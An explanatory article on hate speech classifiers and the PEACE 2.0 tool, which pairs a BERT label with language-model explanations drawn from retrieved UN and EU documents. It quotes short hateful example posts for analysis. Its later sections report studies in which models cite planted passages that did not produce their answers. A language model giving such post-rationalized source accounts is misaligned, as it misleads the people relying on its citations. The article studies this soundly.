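# Explaining hate speech classifiers with retrieved evidence

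## What a hate speech classifier reports and what an explanation could add

A hate speech classifier is a program that sorts a piece of text, usually a social media post, into one of a few categories, most often "hateful" and "not hateful". It outputs a label and a number between 0 and 1. Platforms rely on automated moderation because users post far more than human moderators can read, and many people now have their posts removed or flagged without explanation. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves them unable to interpret or contest the decision. Some researchers have responded by pairing the classifier with a large language model that writes a short justification of the label, sometimes after searching a document collection for supporting material. One such tool, PEACE 2.0 (Damo, Petiot and colleagues, 2026), uses human rights documents to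 justify a classifier's labels.

### Explicit and implicit hate speech

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page gives a common working definition: any communication in speech, writing or behavior that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, color, descent, gender or another part of who they are, such as disability, language or sexual orientation. This is broader than incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, which the law prohibits. The definition protects only people, a limit that matters for borderline posts. Criticism of states, public officials, religious leaders or the tenets of a faith falls outside it.

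Hate speech is explicit when its words are hateful in their dictionary sense, as in the mild example "I hate women." Implicit hate speech disparages a group through coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm, metaphor or insinuation. Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, give the example "Are you sure that Islam is a peaceful religion?" Taken literally, this is a question about a faith and would not fall under the UN definition. It becomes hate speech only when the reader infers the claim that Muslims are violent, and careful readers may well disagree about whether the writer intended that.

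Such differences show up when people label posts. For *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), three crowd workers labeled each of some 19,000 tweets as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. At least two agreed on 95 percent of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 46 percent. Trained annotators then sorted the implicit tweets by type, including irony, stereotypes, claims that one group is inferior, and complaints that the majority is the real victim of racism.

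Classifiers do much worse on implicit hate speech than on explicit hate speech. Ocampo and colleagues built ISHate, a collection of 29,116 messages that later supplied the training data for the classifier in PEACE 2.0, and tested several models on it. They measured performance by F1, which falls when a model flags too much or misses too much and equals 1 for a perfect record. A BERT classifier (explained below) scored 0.82 on explicit hate and 0.38 on implicit hate, probably partly because the training portion held 7,007 explicit messages and only 866 implicit ones. The gap persists with newer and larger models. In the Persian benchmark *ParsHate* (2026), a fine-tuned LLaMA-3 model scored an F1 of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate and between 2 and 5 on implicit hate, depending on the rhetorical strategy. It did worst on posts that allude to history or culture, which made up 48 percent of the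 implicit cases. Readers need background knowledge to see what is wrong with those posts, which is one reason it could help for a tool to look things up before explaining them.

### How the classifier arrives at a label

BERT, a language model from Google, is old by the standards of the field but still regularly used to classify hate speech, mainly because it is cheap and fast to run. According to Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, specialized decision models respond in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model that writes out its answer takes half a second to five seconds.

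A BERT classifier goes through two rounds of training. In the first, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) picked 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles, masked most of them, and trained the model to predict the original tokens from the text on both sides. This round needs no labels and gives the model a general command of the language. The second round, fine-tuning, adapts the model to one task with examples that people have labeled.

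The fine-tuned model's tokenizer first splits a post into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000, breaking rare words into pieces but usually keeping common ones whole. It also puts a special marker before the first token. The model turns each token, including the marker, into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smaller standard version). Twelve layers then update each vector using all the others. The final vector at the marker's position serves as a summary of the whole post.

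Everything specific to hate speech detection happens to that summary vector. A linear layer computes one score per label: it multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, write out this step for a two-label hate classifier. It needs 1,538 new parameters, on top of the roughly 110 million that BERT already has. A function called softmax then converts the two scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If *a* is the score for "hateful" and *b* the score for "not hateful", then

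p(hateful) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose a post gets a score of 1.2 for "hateful" and −0.8 for "not hateful". Raising *e* (about 2.718) to those powers gives 3.32 and 0.45. Dividing 3.32 by their sum, 3.77, gives 0.88, so the classifier outputs "hateful, 0.88". Scores of 5.0 and 3.0 would give the same output, because with two labels the output depends only on the difference between the scores.

A score of 0.88 does not explain why the post might be hateful. The classifier reduces the post to 768 numbers, then to two, then to one, and posts with nothing in common can receive the same score. The score also doesn't guarantee that 88 out of 100 posts with this score are hateful, unless someone has checked the classifier's probabilities against a large set of labeled posts.

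Training does not supply reasons either. During fine-tuning, an algorithm adjusts all the parameters, old and new, to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss for the post above would be about 0.13 if annotators had marked it as hateful and about 2.1 if they had marked it as harmless. It does not depend on why they chose that label. The model can therefore use any regularity in the data that lowers the loss, such as posts that name certain groups often being hateful.

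In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) give two examples of texts containing the word "black" that the same fine-tuned BERT classifier labeled as hate speech. One is a post from the social network Gab calling Black people backward, and the other is a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa. On average, the team's BERT classifiers wrongly flagged about 22 percent of 12,500 *Times* articles that mentioned group names but contained no hate speech outside quotations. The error also depends heavily on which group a text names. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained and tested a classifier 100 times on different splits of a collection of Gab posts, and found a false-positive ratio of 0.03 for posts mentioning "Buddhist" and 1.00 for posts mentioning "bisexual". The average across groups was 0.58. Some groups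 came up rarely in the data, so the extreme values call for some caution. Someone who sees only a label and a probability cannot tell whether a post was flagged for what it said or for the group it mentioned.

### Highlighted words and written text

Explanations of such labels come in two main forms. The first marks words in the post. Words that a person or a model marks as the reason for a label are called a rationale. A related technique, attribution, gives every word a score that estimates how much it affected the classifier's output. Researchers often compare a model's highlights with human ones. To collect the human highlights, they ask annotators to label each post and highlight the words that bear on their judgment, as *X-MuTeST* (2026) describes for an influential 2021 dataset.

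Human highlights are an imperfect reference point. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Disagreeing Rationales* that people who agree on a label may highlight different words to justify it. They put agreement between annotators on that 2021 dataset, HateXplain, at 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Highlights are also limited to the words in the text. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) object in *xList-Hate* that word scores reveal correlations but leave out how factors such as dehumanization or incitement combine into a decision. Implicit hate may also leave nothing useful to highlight, as in the question about Islam, where no word carries the insinuation.

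A written explanation can state what the post leaves unsaid. For each of 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets, ElSherief and colleagues asked annotators to write the implied statement, a short sentence naming a group and what the tweet suggests that group is or does. For the question about Islam, the statement might be "Muslims are violent". A language model can now write many such sentences, as well as longer ones that explain why the implication is harmful.

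A BERT classifier cannot justify its decision because it outputs only two numbers. The justification has to come from a separate language model, the explainer, which in PEACE 2.0 receives the post, the label and the probability. It does not receive the summary vector or the weights that produced the decision, and it can write a fluent justification whether or not the decision was sound.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the explainer with passages from a collection of documents. The developers split the documents into passages in advance and run each through an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. When a post comes in, the same model turns it into a vector, and a search program compares that vector with the stored ones. It often uses the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the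 results. For example, with vectors of only two numbers, a post at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.28 against one at (0.8, −0.6), so the first passage ranks higher. The system puts the top few passages, or a summary of them, in the explainer's prompt, along with the post and an instruction to write an explanation. The explainer can then draw on specific texts as well as its training. A high similarity score shows only that a passage resembles the post, not that it supports any particular claim. In a tool that works this way, the search doesn't affect the label, because the classifier doesn't receive the passages as input.

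### Three things an explanation may be about

An explanation such as "This post is hateful because it expresses disgust at people for their religion" could answer any of three questions.

An explanation may be meant to show why the post is harmful. That is a claim about people and consequences, and the evidence for it comes from research on prejudice, the experience of those targeted, or reports by human rights bodies. Whether the claim is true does not depend on the classifier.

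An explanation may instead be meant to show why the label is correct, in which case it needs a definition of hate speech and an argument that the post meets it. A label that is right under one definition may be doubtful under another. ISHate's annotators worked from Meta's hate speech policy, whereas PEACE 2.0 retrieves its passages from UN and European Union documents.

Finally, the sentence may be a claim about why this classifier gave this label. Checking that claim requires examining the classifier, for instance by changing the post and seeing whether the output changes. No document about hate speech can settle it, because the claim is about the classifier's computation.

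In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) tested six BERT classifiers by replacing words in hateful sentences, such as "These Muslims disgust me so much," with neutral text from a language model. They computed two scores for each original word. Necessity measures how often the label changes when that word is replaced, and sufficiency measures how often the label stays the same when the other words are replaced.

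The sentence is harmful because it expresses contempt for people over their religion and invites others to share it. The label "hateful" is correct because the sentence uses pejorative language about a group defined by an identity factor named in the UN definition. Both explanations depend on the word "disgust". For one of the classifiers, however, "disgust" had a necessity of only 0.2, so removing it usually left the label unchanged, while "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1, so the group's name was enough to produce the label. When the researchers replaced "Muslims" with "women", the same classifier behaved much more as one would hope: the necessity of "disgust" rose to 0.96, and the sufficiency of the group name fell to 0.3. The same reasons justify the label in both sentences, but the classifier relied mainly on the group name in the first and on "disgust" in the second.

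An explanation can describe a post accurately and still mislead a moderator about how the classifier works. A moderator who reads that the post "expresses disgust at people for their religion" may conclude that the classifier responds to disgust, and would then expect a sentence like "I live with two Muslims" to pass. But that classifier flagged 78 percent of neutral or positive statements mentioning Muslims, compared with 2 percent of those mentioning women. Across all six classifiers, the figure for Muslims ranged from 22 to 96 percent.

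Judging a written justification that draws on retrieved documents requires asking four questions: whether the retrieved passages support what it says (groundedness), whether readers find it convincing (plausibility), whether it reflects what produced the classifier's decision (faithfulness), and whether it helps anyone predict what the classifier will do with other posts (simulatability). A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to another.

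## How PEACE 2.0 turns retrieved documents into a justification

Researchers at Université Côte d'Azur in France built PEACE 2.0 as a web tool for content moderators and other researchers. The first version, PEACE, explained a BERT classifier's labels in 2024, but without consulting any documents. It also let users browse five collections of hate speech and generate reworded copies of implicitly hateful messages to use as training data. It won the prize for best demonstration at that year's European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI-2024, *Outstanding Demo Award*, 2024).

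PEACE 2.0 adds an optional search of human rights documents, which its explanations can draw on. It also writes replies to hateful posts, known as counter-speech. Damo and colleagues originally developed the search for these replies. They describe it in detail only for counter-speech, but they state that the explanations use the same mechanism.

This post is an invented example: "Funny how the pool started women-only hours right after the mosque opened. Guess we all live by their rules now." It contains no slur and doesn't name a group. A reader who finds it hateful has inferred the post's unstated claim that Muslims are forcing their customs on everyone else.

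### The label

The post goes first to the classifier, which the team trained on ISHate. The training settings are listed on Hugging Face in the model card for *peace_bert*, the first version's classifier, and PEACE 2.0 appears to use the same model or a very similar one. During fine-tuning, the model processed 32 messages at a time and went through the data four times. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was 0.00002. A weight decay of 0.01 also pulled the parameters slightly toward zero at each step to reduce memorization of individual examples. If the team used all 20,381 original training messages, this comes to about 2,550 adjustments.

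These settings are ordinary, and Ocampo and colleagues used the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes for one of their own ISHate models. The card describes the training as focused on implicit hate speech but gives no scores, so the ISHate experiments are the best available guide to how well such a classifier works. In those experiments, the strongest model on implicit hate was a BERT variant with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities and on reworded copies of the implicit messages. Its F1 score was 0.85 for separating explicit hate from harmless messages and 0.67 for separating implicit hate from them.

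Ocampo and colleagues assembled ISHate from seven existing datasets. It contains 11,247 hateful messages, 1,238 of them implicit. Four annotators with training in linguistics first labeled a trial sample of 100 messages from each source. Their agreement on whether a message was explicit or implicit was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two of them then labeled the rest. A linguist also marked how each implicit message conveys its meaning. About 59 percent require the reader to draw an inference, 49 percent lack context the reader needs, and 16 percent depend on world knowledge. According to the dataset card, Hugging Face's *Implicit and Subtle Hate*, the dataset also includes the group each message targets.

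The classifier in PEACE 2.0 has only two labels, so its output doesn't indicate whether a post is explicit or implicit, or whom it attacks. The language model that writes the explanation has to work that out from the post.

The mix of sources is also a potential problem. All 17,869 harmless messages come from three of the seven datasets, and more than half of them come from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The other four contributed only hateful messages, which make up 45 percent of all hateful messages and 68 percent of the implicit ones. The largest of the four is Multi-Target CONAN. A language model generated its messages, and experts from anti-hate organizations reviewed them, so they probably read differently from forum posts. A classifier could lower its loss by learning to recognize that style, regardless of content.

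For the post about the pool, suppose the classifier returns "hateful, 0.81".

### The documents

*Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025) describes how the team assembled the document collection in advance. They wanted replies to hate speech to cite facts, and they used only official sources to avoid misinformation from the web. They asked GPT-5 for search terms related to seven frequently targeted groups and a catch-all category for others. The terms include "Islamophobia", "glass ceiling" and "illegal aliens", and general ones such as "hate speech laws".

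The researchers searched for each term in the United Nations Digital Library, the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, and the website of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. They collected English-language documents from 2000 to 2025, removed duplicates and converted the files to plain text. A program then split the text into passages at blank lines and divided paragraphs longer than 150 tokens at the ends of sentences. This produced 3,173,630 passages from 32,792 documents. The documents include EU directives, UN resolutions, statements by advocacy groups, and surveys such as a 2024 report on the experiences of Muslims in the EU.

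The collection covers the groups unevenly, as the table shows. Another 13,468 documents concern human rights in general. For the last column, the team ran the search on ten hateful messages about each group and recorded where the top three passages came from.

| Target group | UN documents | EU documents | Messages that retrieved at least one EU passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8,040 | 13 | 0 of 10 |
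| People of color | 4,840 | 38 | 1 of 10 |
| Migrants | 3,784 | 61 | 3 of 10 |
| People with disabilities | 1,718 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Muslims | 406 | 11 | 10 of 10 |
| Jews | 178 | 29 | 3 of 10 |
| LGBT+ people | 164 | 22 | 5 of 10 |

The collection has about 43 times as many documents on women as on LGBT+ people. A few documents can be enough if one contains the right passage, but the explanations then depend on a few sources. For all ten anti-Muslim messages, the system retrieved at least one EU passage, although the collection has only 11 EU documents on Muslims. An explanation of a post about Muslims in India or the United States may therefore rest on findings about Europe. Damo and colleagues acknowledge the uneven coverage and note that the documents' formal language is a poor match for social media.

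A more basic difficulty is that a reply and an explanation need different evidence. Employment figures help answer the claim that migrants take people's jobs, but a definition of hate speech is more useful for justifying the label "hateful". The collection contains documents on hate speech law, but the search ranks passages by similarity to the post, and a post about a swimming pool and a mosque doesn't look much like a legal definition.

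The search terms also slant the evidence. Many of them concern discrimination, so even a harmless post that mentions a protected group is likely to bring up passages about that group's mistreatment. If the classifier wrongly flags "I live with two Muslims", the search could easily pair that label with an accurate official report on anti-Muslim hatred.

### The search

The embedding model BGE-M3 turns the passages and the post into vectors. FAISS, a library for searching large sets of vectors, then finds the three passages whose vectors have the highest inner product with the post's. The system discards duplicates, which are a concern because UN resolutions often repeat whole paragraphs from earlier ones.

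The query contains only the post, not its label, so the search doesn't look specifically for evidence that the post is hateful or harmless. The search ranks passages without checking whether any of them is good enough, so even a post with no relevant material in the collection gets its three nearest passages.

The team chose BGE-M3 after comparing it with two other methods. BM25, a standard keyword method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, gives more weight to rare words and corrects for passage length. Sentence-BERT, like BGE-M3, compares vectors, so it can match a post about a mosque with a passage about "Muslim places of worship". In the counter-speech study, Damo and colleagues ran all three methods on 5,003 hateful messages from Multi-Target CONAN. Four language models, including the three now in PEACE 2.0, each wrote a reply based on each set of results. JudgeLM,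 a language model trained to compare texts, then chose between each reply and one the same model had written without retrieval.

Replies based on BGE-M3 won 62 to 84 percent of these comparisons, depending on which language model wrote them. The range was 52 to 79 percent for Sentence-BERT and 50 to 70 percent for BM25. For all four language models, the BGE-M3 replies were also the closest in meaning to the text they were based on.

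This is decent evidence that BGE-M3 was the best of the three for writing replies, but weaker evidence about explanations. The judge's instructions favored replies with more facts, which helps any method that supplies facts. The scores also measure the finished replies, and people did not grade the retrieved passages for relevance. Every message in the test was hateful, but PEACE 2.0 also has to explain why the classifier labeled a post harmless.

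The number of passages is also a compromise, set at three because replies on social media have to be short. In a test on 80 messages, two language models rated how well the replies used the evidence. The average score rose from 4.34 out of 5 with one passage to 4.42 with three and 4.64 with five, while the conciseness score fell slightly. An explanation for a moderator could be longer and might benefit from more passages.

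For the post about the pool, suppose the search returns these three passages:

- a survey finding that many Muslims in the EU have experienced harassment (similarity 0.62)
- a UN report criticizing politicians who portray Muslims as a threat to national culture (0.60)
- an EU report on local disputes over new mosques (0.57)

### The summary and the explanation

The user picks one of three language models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Command R7B. All three are small by current standards, with between 7 and 8 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. The chosen model condenses the three passages into a short summary and then writes the explanation.

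The summary saves space in the prompt, and in the counter-speech study it also improved the replies. On the same 80 messages, the score for use of evidence was 4.42 with summaries and 4.04 with full passages. The replies were also shorter with summaries, averaging 54 tokens instead of 174. But summarizing can introduce errors. A small model may drop a qualification, such as the year or country of a survey, and the explanation will then be based on the altered version. In the counter-speech study, the model summarized each passage separately, and the researchers stored each summary with its source's identifier. PEACE 2.0 joins the passages first and produces a single summary, which makes it harder to trace a statement to its source document.

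In the counter-speech study, writing with retrieval took roughly 9 to 19 times as much computation as writing without it, mainly because of the three summaries. PEACE 2.0 needs only one summary, so the difference should be smaller, but generating an explanation for every post on a large platform would still take far more computation than labeling it.

For the example, the summary might read: "Many Muslims in the EU report harassment. A UN report criticizes politicians who portray Muslims as a threat to national culture, and local disputes over new mosques are common."

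The language model then receives a second prompt containing the post, the label, the probability and the summary. It might write: "This message is hateful because it suggests that Muslims impose their customs on everyone else. Human rights bodies have warned that portraying Muslims as a threat encourages harassment."

The first sentence of this explanation is the language model's own interpretation of the post. No retrieved passage mentions swimming pools, and the classifier supplied only the word "hateful" and a number. The second sentence draws on the summary, which mentions harassment and hostile portrayals separately, but the language model added the claim that one encourages the other. PEACE 2.0 displays the three passages and their similarity scores next to the explanation, so a user can catch this kind of addition by reading the passages closely. The scores alone aren't enough, because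 they don't measure whether the passages support the explanation.

### What each component receives

PEACE 2.0 runs the post through the classifier and the search separately, and combines their results only in the prompt for the explanation.

| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | The post | A label and a probability |
| BGE-M3 and FAISS | The post and the stored passages | Three passages with similarity scores |
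| Language model, first prompt | The three passages | A summary |
| Language model, second prompt | The post, label, probability and summary | The explanation |

The classifier never receives the retrieved documents, so turning retrieval off or replacing the whole collection with unrelated texts would not change the label or its probability. Retrieval can therefore improve the explanation of a label but not correct a wrong label.

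The language model receives no information about how the classifier reached its label. If the classifier had labeled the post about the pool "not hateful, 0.81", the search would have returned the same three passages, and the summary would have been much the same. The language model would then have had to explain why the post is not hateful, with a summary about the harassment of Muslims in its prompt. Damo and colleagues list the prompt's contents but don't publish its wording, so it is unclear whether the model may disagree with the label or has to defend it.

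This separation also matters when the label is right. Two classifiers could both return "hateful, 0.81" for this post, one because of the word "mosque" and the other because of the sarcastic second sentence. The language model would receive the same prompt in both cases, so its explanation couldn't show which classifier produced the label.

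## Whether the retrieved text supports the explanation

Groundedness is how well the retrieved passages support the statements in an explanation. Anyone with both texts can check it, even without access to the classifier. For example, a passage reporting that many Muslims in the EU have experienced harassment supports the statement "Some Muslims in Europe face harassment" but not "Harassment of Muslims is rising", even if the second statement is true.

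Papers on RAG often call this property "faithfulness". *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025), for example, defines faithfulness as the extent to which a response is grounded in the context provided. Researchers who study model explanations, however, usually use the word to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) records both meanings.

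The double meaning is a particular problem for PEACE 2.0, because Damo and colleagues report a "faithfulness" score for explanations of a classifier's labels. "Groundedness" is the safer name, because the score compares the explanation with the retrieved evidence and doesn't show how the classifier reached the label.

### The automatic scores for PEACE 2.0

The team generated explanations and counter-speech replies for 100 hateful messages, 20 from each of five datasets, half explicit and half implicit. Three of their automatic scores compare the generated text with the retrieved evidence.

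| Average score | Explanations, explicit hate | Explanations, implicit hate | Replies, explicit hate | Replies, implicit hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the evidence | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Entailment by the evidence | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Contradiction by the evidence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Damo and colleagues call the similarity score "faithfulness". It measures how closely the Sentence-BERT vectors of the explanation and the evidence point in the same direction, and is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated texts. Texts on the same topic tend to score high whether or not they agree. "Many Muslims report harassment" and "Few Muslims report harassment" differ by one word, so their vectors will usually be close, although evidence for one is evidence against the other.

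A score of 0.57 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The explanations were just as similar to the posts they explained (0.57 for explicit hate and 0.56 for implicit hate) as to the evidence. Damo and colleagues don't report how similar the evidence was to explanations written without retrieval. An explanation of an anti-Muslim post would probably resemble a report on anti-Muslim discrimination even if the language model had never received the report, so part of the score reflects the shared topic.

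The other two scores come from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The three probabilities sum to 1. In their counter-speech study, Damo and colleagues used the evidence as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis, and PEACE 2.0 appears to do the same.

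The premise "Many Muslims in the EU report harassment" entails "Some Muslims in the EU report harassment" and contradicts "No Muslims in the EU report harassment." It is neutral toward "Hostile portrayals of Muslims encourage harassment" because it doesn't mention causes. The invented explanation of the swimming pool post contained a claim much like this last one.

Subtracting the two reported probabilities from 1 leaves an average neutral probability of about 0.69 for explicit hate and 0.74 for implicit hate. The NLI model therefore assigned most of the probability to the evidence neither supporting nor contradicting the explanation. The averages don't show whether a quarter of the explanations had strong support or all of them had a little.

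Damo and colleagues cite low contradiction scores to conclude that the explanations are aligned with the retrieved content, but a text can also avoid contradicting the evidence by saying nothing that the evidence covers. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) used a language model to score how well answers to 250 biomedical questions agreed with the retrieved text. Answers written with retrieval scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while answers written without it scored 0.978 because there was no retrieved text for them to contradict.

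The table also shows that text more similar to the evidence is not always better supported by it. The replies were more similar to the evidence than the explanations were, but less entailed by it. Text that stays on the topic of its sources but makes its own claims would show this pattern.

### How reliable the scores are

Neither similarity nor entailment is a dependable test for a single explanation. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) built a detector from embedding similarity, NLI scores and word-level matching, and set its threshold to catch about 95 percent of unsupported answers. The detector worked almost perfectly when Sinha had swapped in the unsupported answers from other questions. On errors that ChatGPT had produced, which stayed close to the source in topic and style, it also flagged every supported answer. Similarity alone and entailment alone did no better. A language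 model judging the same kind of answers wrongly flagged only 7 percent of the supported ones, but caught 67 percent of the errors. With its threshold relaxed to catch 67 percent, the detector would still have flagged about 78 percent of the supported answers.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared AI-generated claims with the transcripts of the videos they cited. Claims closer to the transcript in wording and meaning were unsupported less often. A low similarity score may therefore be a useful warning, but a high one is not enough to show that the retrieved text supports an explanation.

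The evidence on entailment is also discouraging. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared NLI scores for machine-written summaries of clinical trials with human annotations of unsupported claims and found almost no correlation (−0.058). It recommends NLI for spotting broad trends and human review for finding unsupported claims.

An entailment score can also understate how well the retrieved passages support an explanation. An explanation both interprets the post and makes claims about the world. The passages should support the claims about the world, but no UN report can entail that a particular joke about a swimming pool insinuates something about Muslims. A single score for the whole explanation mixes the two, so PEACE 2.0's entailment score of 0.26 doesn't mean that three quarters of what the explanations claim is unsupported.

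A better check would be to split the explanation into separate claims and identify what kind of support each one needs. In the pool example, "this message suggests that Muslims impose their customs on everyone else" has to be checked against the post, and "Human rights bodies have warned that portraying Muslims as a threat encourages harassment" against the passages. The passages don't support the second claim, because they describe the portrayals and the harassment without linking them.

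### Facts and criteria

An explanation can be fully grounded in the retrieved evidence and still fail to justify the label. Suppose the explanation of the pool post were only "Many Muslims in the EU report harassment." The evidence would entail that statement, which gives no reason to call the post hateful.

To justify the label, an explanation needs a definition of hate speech (the criterion) and an argument that the post meets it (the interpretation). Someone who thinks the pool post only criticizes the pool's management would dispute the interpretation, and statistics on harassment wouldn't settle the disagreement.

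Facts that refute a stereotype don't by themselves explain why a post is hateful. If a post claims that immigrants increase crime, crime statistics may show that the claim is false. But false statements are often harmless, as when someone gets the opening date of a mosque wrong, and a person can use an accurate statistic to disparage a whole group. Some hateful posts make no checkable claim.

*Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) builds this distinction into FIRE, a system that writes counter-speech. FIRE first sorts a hateful post into one of five categories and searches the web only if the category is misinformation, stereotype or conspiracy theory. For dehumanizing posts, such as "Refugees are parasites," the recommended reply appeals to moral, legal and social norms. For expressions of disgust or contempt without a factual claim, the recommended reply appeals to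 empathy and social norms.

Those last two categories make up 2,421 of the 4,784 posts, or 51 percent, in the dataset that Nath and colleagues assembled. The share is about 70 percent for posts attacking women and 32 percent for posts attacking Muslims. These figures depend on how the team chose the posts, so they may not hold for social media in general. Still, they suggest that a large collection of facts may be least useful for posts attacking women, even though PEACE 2.0 has far more documents on women than on any other targeted group.

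An explainer has to establish that a post is hateful, which FIRE doesn't have to do because it is designed to answer hateful posts. The explainer therefore needs a criterion for all five categories. Even for a post full of false statistics, corrections alone would show only that the writer is wrong, not that the post is hateful.

Facts can still help with interpretation, especially for implicit hate. A UN report that criticizes politicians for portraying Muslims as a threat to national culture is evidence that this theme is common in anti-Muslim rhetoric. That makes the hostile reading of the pool post more plausible, although it can't establish what this writer meant. A document explaining a coded phrase could also give a moderator background they lack.

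The search in PEACE 2.0 may not return a definition, so the simplest solution would be to include the same definition in every prompt and use the search only for background facts. Some other systems retrieve the relevant policy itself.

### Whether the passage was the source

Even when a passage supports a statement, the language model may not have taken the statement from it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was probably trained on many texts about anti-Muslim discrimination. It could generate a sentence based on that training that happens to match a retrieved passage, and the output would look the same as if it had used the passage.

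Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate these two cases. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document is among those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal influence on the statement.

The second condition is citation correctness, which most evaluations measure. A citation that meets this condition but not the third is correct but not faithful. For example, a model may already have the answer "Berlin" from its training and only then find a passage to cite. If the passage states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the citation is correct, even though the model didn't use the passage to reach its answer. Wallat and colleagues call this practice post-rationalization.

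PEACE 2.0 displays its three passages beside the explanation, so readers may assume that the explanation came from them. But relying on official documents protects against misinformation only in statements that the language model takes from those documents. If someone corrects an outdated report in the collection, statements that the model generates from its training won't change.

### The planting probe

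Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They used Natural Questions, a dataset of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a question and five passages, and writes an answer with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short cited statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
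3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

A few words pasted at the end of a passage don't really support the answer, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore them. When the researchers added such words to a passage that Command R+ had judged relevant but not cited, the model then cited it in 57 percent of cases. The rate was 55 percent for passages it had cited for something else and 12 percent for randomly chosen passages.

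Wallat and colleagues summarize this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 percent of citations. That figure comes from the condition with the highest rate, after deliberate tampering, and counts only cases where the original statement reappeared in the second answer, so it isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations name the wrong source.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

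On Natural Questions, the citation moved to the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims, or 14.0 percent. The rates on three other datasets were 14.8, 9.1 and 2.9 percent. Khan and Bhuyan also give a pooled rate of 10.7 percent, which they call exploratory because they had not planned to calculate it. Their counts for the four datasets total 170 of 1,987, or 8.6 percent, so the pooled figure presumably weights the datasets differently.

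The control measures how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words. Subtracting this rate from the rate with the planted words isolates their effect. In the main test, the control rate is zero because the researchers chose passages that the model had not cited for the claim, and removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly. The planted words therefore account for all of the 14.0 percent.

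Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited 58 of these 69 passages (84 percent) somewhere in its new answer. But in the control, without planted words, it cited all 69, because the researchers had selected passages that it cited. The 84 percent rate was therefore not evidence of post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations for the planted claim itself, the rate fell to 13 percent.

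The control doesn't explain why the figure was 57 percent in the first study and 14 percent in the second, because it subtracts nothing in the comparable condition. The studies used different models and citation formats, planted different amounts of text, and counted cases differently. Each figure is best read as a result for one model in one setup.

Both results also have a more charitable interpretation. After the planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the answer, so a model told to cite its sources might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies. The probe shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory.

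van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a mechanism that fits this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the three language models in PEACE 2.0. They ran the model on each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which of them changed its tendency to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same entity, such as "Uganda". The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive parts.

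The percentages can't be applied to PEACE 2.0 because all three studies used question answering, where answers are short and one passage often contains the fact needed. Explanations of hate speech are longer and more interpretive, and PEACE 2.0 doesn't prompt the language model to cite sources for individual statements.

### Swapping the retrieved passages

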